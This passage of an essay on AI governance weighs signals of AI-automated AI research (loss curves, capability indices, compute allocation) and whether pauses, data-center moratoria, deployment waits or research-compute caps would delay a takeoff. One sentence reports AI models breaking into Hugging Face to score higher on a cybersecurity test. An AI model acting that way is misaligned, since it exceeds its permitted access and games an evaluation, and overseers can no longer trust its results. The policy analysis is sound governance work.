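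Loss can be an early signal for people inside the company. They know it as soon as pretraining ends, before later training and release, and Kaplan says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. METR dates the break to February, but outsiders didn't see the record until OpenAI published it nine months later, in November. Pachocki writes that publishing it was not an easy decision because it gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Anthropic released its own curve in December, but neither company has to publish the next one.

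A sudden fall in loss can also have causes other than an AI takeoff. gw (2026), in the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then had a large stock of chips on which to train bigger models. In that case the hardware overhang caused the fall, and AI doing research need not have contributed. gw offers this only as a baseline that other explanations should have to improve on, which seems fair.

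Raschka wishes for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help settle the matter. If loss fell faster with no more compute per model, the reason would have to be better methods, though that would not show whether people or AI had found them.

The measurement may be partly at fault. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact, and notes that OpenAI admits it tested on a small amount of text. The newsletter expresses doubt that this explains the curve. Models also divide text into tokens differently, which affects the score and makes companies hard to compare.

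The more serious problem is that loss changed little between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models improved enormously. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model tries tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Anyone who relied on loss would have missed the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

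Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* studies models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the leading laboratories are similar. If they are, their models could keep improving at about half the usual pace while loss stays flat.

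### Breaks in capability trends

Capability scores cover both stages of training, and outsiders can produce them without a laboratory's permission once a model is public. But scores have also accelerated when AI was doing very little AI research. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived.

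A later break may have the same cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Many people attribute the later break to AI systems that help write Anthropic's code. nostalgebraist asks why the cause isn't just reasoning training, which Anthropic began a year after OpenAI. If each company's trend can break for a reason like this, breaks are fairly common even when no acceleration is approaching, so each one is weaker evidence that an acceleration is coming.

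The indices also don't match the loss data: OpenAI's loss breaks its trend, while two capability indices do not. In a December 5 note, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized that models differ in how well they use many tokens of output. Loss is measured one token at a time, so it would not capture that difference. METR describes the note as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual research.

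Tests are also nearing the limits of what they can measure, and they will miss any acceleration beyond those limits. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that the skills most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Earlier in the year, METR could establish only that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the limit of the test.

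### How much of the research AI does

The share of research that AI performs is closer than construction to what a planner wants to know, because it tracks the feedback loop directly. Anthropic estimates that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

In a simple model, AI does a share s of the research work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace. Research then goes 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as fast.

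| Share of the work AI does | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times |
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

A 26% share is far too low for a tenfold acceleration, but that acceleration may not be far off, because most of the speed-up comes at the end. Between March and August, the odds that AI led a given piece of work rose about 35-fold, from 1 to 99 to roughly 1 to 3. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the share would reach 90% between four and five months after August. Two data points are too few to support a forecast, and Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Still, the calculation shows that this signal could go from faint to urgent within a year.

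The table inflates AI's apparent effect by ignoring the time spent waiting for experiments. The share of work done by AI is also hard to interpret. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, calls it a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does. If AI systems fix a thousand small bugs that no engineer would have bothered with, AI's share of the work rises sharply but research hardly speeds up.

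Output figures have a similar weakness. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive, which is a large gain but much smaller than the increase in code.

Only the company can see the underlying evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies. Anthropic also uses its own models to judge how much of the work is AI-led. Its earlier attempts to measure AI's effect on research did not convince outsiders. In May 2026 METR criticized a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report, citing the small sample,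 the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

Outside inspectors help, but even one who is allowed to see everything may not be able to tell whether an acceleration has begun. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Both METR and Anthropic's researchers were quite uncertain about how to interpret much of that evidence.

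Anyone can study public records of discoveries without permission. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined records from computer security, mathematics and algorithms for signs that discoveries were coming faster. But a discovery appears after the AI that made it, and AI may advance mathematics for years without being much good at running a research program.

### Where the chips are working

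The remaining candidate signal is how a company divides its compute between research and customers. If the hardware for an acceleration is already running, the company can move chips to research instead of building more data centers, and satellite images would not show the change.

Changes in the share of compute a company uses for research and training matter more than the level. OpenAI already used about half its compute for these purposes in 2025, and a large training run can raise the share for a few months without any automation. A steady rise over several quarters would be harder to explain this way, particularly if the company were also turning down paying customers.

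Outsiders could try to infer a rise in the share of compute used for research and training. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses half to serve customers. Within a year its stock grows to 400 units, while the compute its customers use only doubles, to 100. That leaves 300 units for research and training, whose share has risen from 50% to 75%. In practice, outsiders don't know how much compute customers use. Revenue and the number of tokens served are rough substitutes, and both mislead when software gets more efficient. If a company learns to serve its customers with a tenth of the chips, the freed compute may go to research or new customers, or sit idle.

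Accounting categories can hide the shift. Running an AI researcher counts as inference, as does answering a customer's question. A company that reported only training and inference could reassign half its inference chips to automated researchers without changing the published split. Chan and colleagues therefore ask for data on how companies divide research spending among people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that do research. They want governments to consider requiring standard reports, because existing rules either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators a company must report.

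Even a good report of this kind would come late, because a company can reassign its chips in days and quarterly figures may be months old when they appear. The cloud companies that own the chips might notice sooner that a tenant had stopped serving customers, but they have little reason to tell anyone. The split could give timely warning only if auditors had continuous access or companies had to report large reallocations in advance.

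### Adding weak signals together

Each of these measures is weaker evidence than the rare construction surge in the first example, but several together could in principle be as strong. If three independent signals are each twice as likely when an acceleration is approaching, their combined ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which raises a 10% estimate to 47%.

The three signals are probably not independent. A laboratory that finally puts a large stock of chips to good use may show a lower loss, better test scores and more work done by AI within a few months, all for the same reason. If the signals share one cause, they deserve little more weight than one of them alone, which would raise the estimate only to 18%. A planner should therefore prefer signals that could fail separately, such as an inspector's findings inside one company and a rise in discoveries that outsiders can count for themselves.

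## Whether slower construction would bring the warning back

Slowing construction is an obvious way to try to regain the lost warning, but for years some people who worried about AI argued that the safest course was to develop powerful AI early, before the world had many chips to run it on.

### The case for going early

The argument is about hardware overhang, which exists when there is much more compute than AI systems use effectively. If developers put chips to work as they arrive, the best AI at any moment already uses much of the world's computing power. A better algorithm then raises capability only in small steps, because there are few spare chips for thousands of extra copies, and people have time to study each step. If powerful AI arrives late, after chips have accumulated, the first good system can run on all of them.

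OpenAI made this case in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement its chief executive, Sam Altman, published in February 2023. Altman wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination was an early arrival of AGI and a slow takeoff. One reason to expect the two together was "less of a compute overhang".

A LessWrong post, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, adds that the supply of compute could jump later, through new technology or a sudden increase in funding. It also warns that a ban on large training runs would directly enlarge the overhang. On this view, it makes sense to give up some time before a takeoff to have more during it, when time is worth more.

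Within a year of OpenAI's 2023 statement, the press reported that Altman wanted to raise trillions of dollars for chip production. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, discusses this in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* It calls the statement's argument an excuse for rushing ahead that Altman's own drive for more hardware exposed as hollow.

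That seems mostly right. Altman could reply that chips create no overhang if they are used immediately, as OpenAI's generally have been. But the argument depended on compute being scarce when AI becomes powerful, and OpenAI's computing capacity has grown roughly 70-fold since the end of 2023.

The supplement's other objections would apply even if Altman had bought no chips. An AI that needs a large share of the world's compute might be just clever enough to find much better algorithms, and a thousand faster AIs could follow soon after. There is plenty of room for better algorithms, since a human brain runs on less power than a large light bulb. And if training takes most of the compute, the same chips can run many copies of the AI as soon as training ends.

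AI Impacts accepts the last point in a comment on *Cruxes for overhang*, but doubts that small changes in the ratio between training and running costs should affect decisions. Its definition of overhang, how far laboratories could quickly raise capabilities if allowed to, is more useful for judging a pause.

### Holding back the right thing

An acceleration needs both capable AI and enough running hardware, so a measure delays it only by delaying whichever of the two comes last.

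The developer from the earlier examples has 6.8 million H100e at the end of 2026, and its stock grows 2.6-fold a year. In this example, its AI would become good enough at the end of 2027, and a one-year pause in AI development would delay this by a full year, which is a generous assumption. The table shows when the acceleration starts.

| Measure during 2027 | Requirement of 5 million H100e | Requirement of 68 million H100e |
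|---|---|---|
| None | end of 2027 | spring 2029 |
| No new data centers started | end of 2027 | spring 2030 |
| AI development paused, construction continues | end of 2028 | spring 2029 |
| Both | end of 2028 | spring 2030 |

A moratorium on construction achieves nothing if the chips needed for the acceleration are already running. If they are not, construction catches up during a pause in AI development, so the pause achieves nothing. A government would have to choose between the two policies without knowing which case applied, because the hardware requirement is so uncertain.

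### A moratorium on new data centers

A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so a ban on new sites in 2027 would mostly affect the installed stock in 2029. Owners could also put better chips, such as Nvidia's Rubin, into the buildings they have. A law meant to limit the stock would therefore have to cover chips as well as buildings. It would also have to apply abroad, or the companies would build there.

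Even a complete freeze might not delay an acceleration for long. Suppose a developer had 6.8 million H100e at the end of 2026, no developer could add chips after that, and an acceleration needed 68 million H100e with the software of that date. If the requirement then fell sixfold a year, it would reach 6.8 million after 15 months. Without the freeze, the developer would have met the falling requirement after ten months. The delay would probably be longer than five months, because researchers with fewer chips for experiments would also improve the software more slowly. If the requirement hardly fell, the freeze would hold back the acceleration for as long as it lasted.

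A moratorium would give more warning. Construction is a weak signal today because companies are building heavily anyway. Under a moratorium, any new campus would be either illegal or specially licensed, so outsiders would have good reason to ask what it was for. This advantage would disappear when the ban ended. If chip factories kept running during the ban, companies could stockpile chips and then rush to build sites for them, and that rush would be as hard to interpret as the current boom.

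### A year without training

A pause in training does not stop data-center construction. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute when the pause begins. After a year of 2.6-fold growth it has 260, but it trained its best model with at most 100 units.

The size of the jump in effective compute after the pause depends on what the researchers did during it. If they continued small experiments and made training six times as efficient, the 260 units are equivalent to 1,560 at the old efficiency. The first run after the pause can then use almost 16 times as much effective compute as the last one before it. Without a pause, the company might have reached the same level in four quarterly steps, each roughly doubling effective compute.

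The company reaches nearly the same point whether or not it trains anything in 2027, because a run that starts in January 2028 has the same chips and almost the same methods in both cases. If it skips training in 2027, its researchers go without the help of that year's models, and the public loses the chance to see those models coming.

Stopping research as well makes a real difference. The company restarts with hardware on schedule and software a year behind. Effective compute normally grows 15.6-fold a year (2.6 × 6), so the missing factor of six costs:

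ln(6) ÷ ln(15.6) = 0.65 years

That is about eight months. Continued construction takes back the other four.

| What stops for a year | Compute at the end | Jump at the restart | Lasting postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 260 | 15.6-fold | little |
| Training runs and research | 260 | 2.6-fold | about 8 months |
| Training runs, research and hardware growth | 100 | none | 12 months |

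These figures assume that capability depends only on effective compute and that both growth rates hold steady. They also assume that the first two rows can be cleanly separated, which would be hard to do. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said OpenAI was forced to pause its model training because AI models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face to score higher on a cybersecurity test. But The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, and describes the company's compute as having "moved rather than stopped".

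A pause can be worth having even with more chips available at the end of it. A government could use the year to pass laws, set up inspections or negotiate with China. After the pause, a regulator could let training runs grow in steps, as they would have done without it, rather than let developers use all the extra chips at once. If time is most valuable when dangerous systems are close, as the case for going early assumes, that is an argument for pausing once they are close.

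Construction might also stop. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) opposes a pause, arguing that it would probably end the investment boom, which would be hard to restart. If so, the overhang would be smaller than in the table, and someone who wants more time might welcome the end of the boom. Investors' reaction to a year's pause is hard to predict. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced a six-week delay.

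### Anthropic's six weeks

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would begin pretraining its next frontier model in January instead of November. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from training and inference to safety and security. No incident prompted the decision, and Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

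The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) describes this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and thinks it is slightly too low. It comes from the group's takeoff model, which simulates how AI takes over AI research and speeds up the development of its successors. The group added the delay to the model and assumed that other research and development would continue. The inputs are very uncertain, so the possible results span a wide range around the median.

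The number is less strange than it looks. In six weeks at recent rates, training efficiency improves by about 23%, and Anthropic's stock of chips grows by about 17%, or roughly 700,000 H100e. The January run can use all of that. The main loss is six weeks of help from the new model. If doing without it makes research 5 to 7% slower, the cost over 42 days is two to three days. (This is a rough check, and the group's model is far more detailed.)

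Amodei wrote in a footnote that smaller-scale research would let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. The next Claude may come out several weeks late even if the later systems that the AI Futures Project worries about arrive almost on time.

A second commitment would probably matter more. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if this rule applied throughout a takeoff, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The delays add up because the wait applies to every new model.

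Amodei wants a law that initially sets the wait at 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same takeoff model and found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These results agree with Lifland's figures, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the same takeoff model.

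Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that superintelligence is six generations of Claude away and considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Six such waits would delay it by only 84 days, even if researchers could do nothing during them.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, prefers waits of this kind to delays in training because better algorithms pile up while training is on hold. Under annawang's proposal, a developer files a digital fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor and may use that version only for safety testing until the wait is over. Training continues, so each new model is a smaller step from the last.

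### Limits on what the chips do

Limiting how companies use their compute can have a similar effect to a hardware shortage without stopping construction. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research. In one example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

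A simple calculation gives about the same answer. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.3. A company whose compute stock grows fourfold a year takes just over a year to grow by that much, so the cap sets its research compute back by about a year. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, the delay is a year and a half. Slower construction therefore makes a cap more effective, even if a moratorium alone would do little. A cap might also slow construction, since companies would have far more compute left for customers and less reason to build more.

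elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, slightly favor caps over rules that require researchers to use older models. A cap slows research immediately, whereas a lag has more of its effect later, so they would ideally combine the two.

| Measure | Effect on installed stock | Effect on delay | Effect on notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on new data centers | small for about two years, then large | none if existing chips are enough | good while the ban lasts |
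| Training pause | none, if investors keep paying | hardware delay shrinks as chips accumulate | none from construction, and fewer new models to observe |
| Cap on research use | none directly | about a year in one estimate | good if auditors check it |

The last entry is important because observers can no longer tell from construction how companies use their chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that companies should regularly report how much compute goes to capability research, safety research and customers, with outside auditors checking the figures. Nearly every other limit, including a waiting period, depends on these audited reports, because a company could otherwise use unmonitored chips to break the rules.

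The weakness of a cap is that a company can abandon it quickly. The proposal *AI breakout time* borrows an idea from nuclear arms control, where breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb after abandoning an agreement. A developer short of chips would need a year or more to build a site if it broke a construction ban, but only days to reassign chips if it broke a cap, so auditors would have to notice within days. The proposal includes an option to limit how many chips any one organization may hold, which would lengthen the breakout time if the organization could not rent more from others.

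Some of the compute that a cap frees could go to safety research instead of customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that can find extra compute for safety research by taking it from customers or from capability research. In the model, taking it from customers early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. The best rule tested that also cuts capability research improves on this by less than one percentage point. These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured. If they are roughly right, how the chips are used matters more than the delay, and a company could start moving compute to safety research without agreeing to slow down.

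### The pacing proposals and the companies that already have chips

The two best-known pacing proposals from inside the AI companies would not limit construction. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It doesn't mention chips or data centers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and a power to block dangerous training or deployment. Anthropic's announced steps do not reduce its roughly $895 billion in spending commitments.

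Amodei does want to restrict hardware in China, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills he supports for this purpose. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that compute will increasingly determine how fast a country can do AI research. A limit on use preserves that advantage, while an American construction ban would gradually erode it.

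Critics suspect the companies want rules that keep competitors out. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists regulatory capture among the first objections to the July letter, along with the objection that the industry could stop the work itself. The signatories answer that each company is under pressure not to slow down alone.

The objection is strongest against a construction ban. Five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A ban would protect their position, since newcomers could not build their own data centers and would have to rent from them. A percentage cap has a milder version of the same problem. Under a 15% cap, a company with 7 million H100e could still use about a million for research, more than many smaller laboratories have in total. A rival with 500,000 could use only 75,000. Lawmakers could exempt small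 developers, or set the limit in H100e instead of as a percentage. A fixed limit would also keep research compute from growing each time another data center opened.
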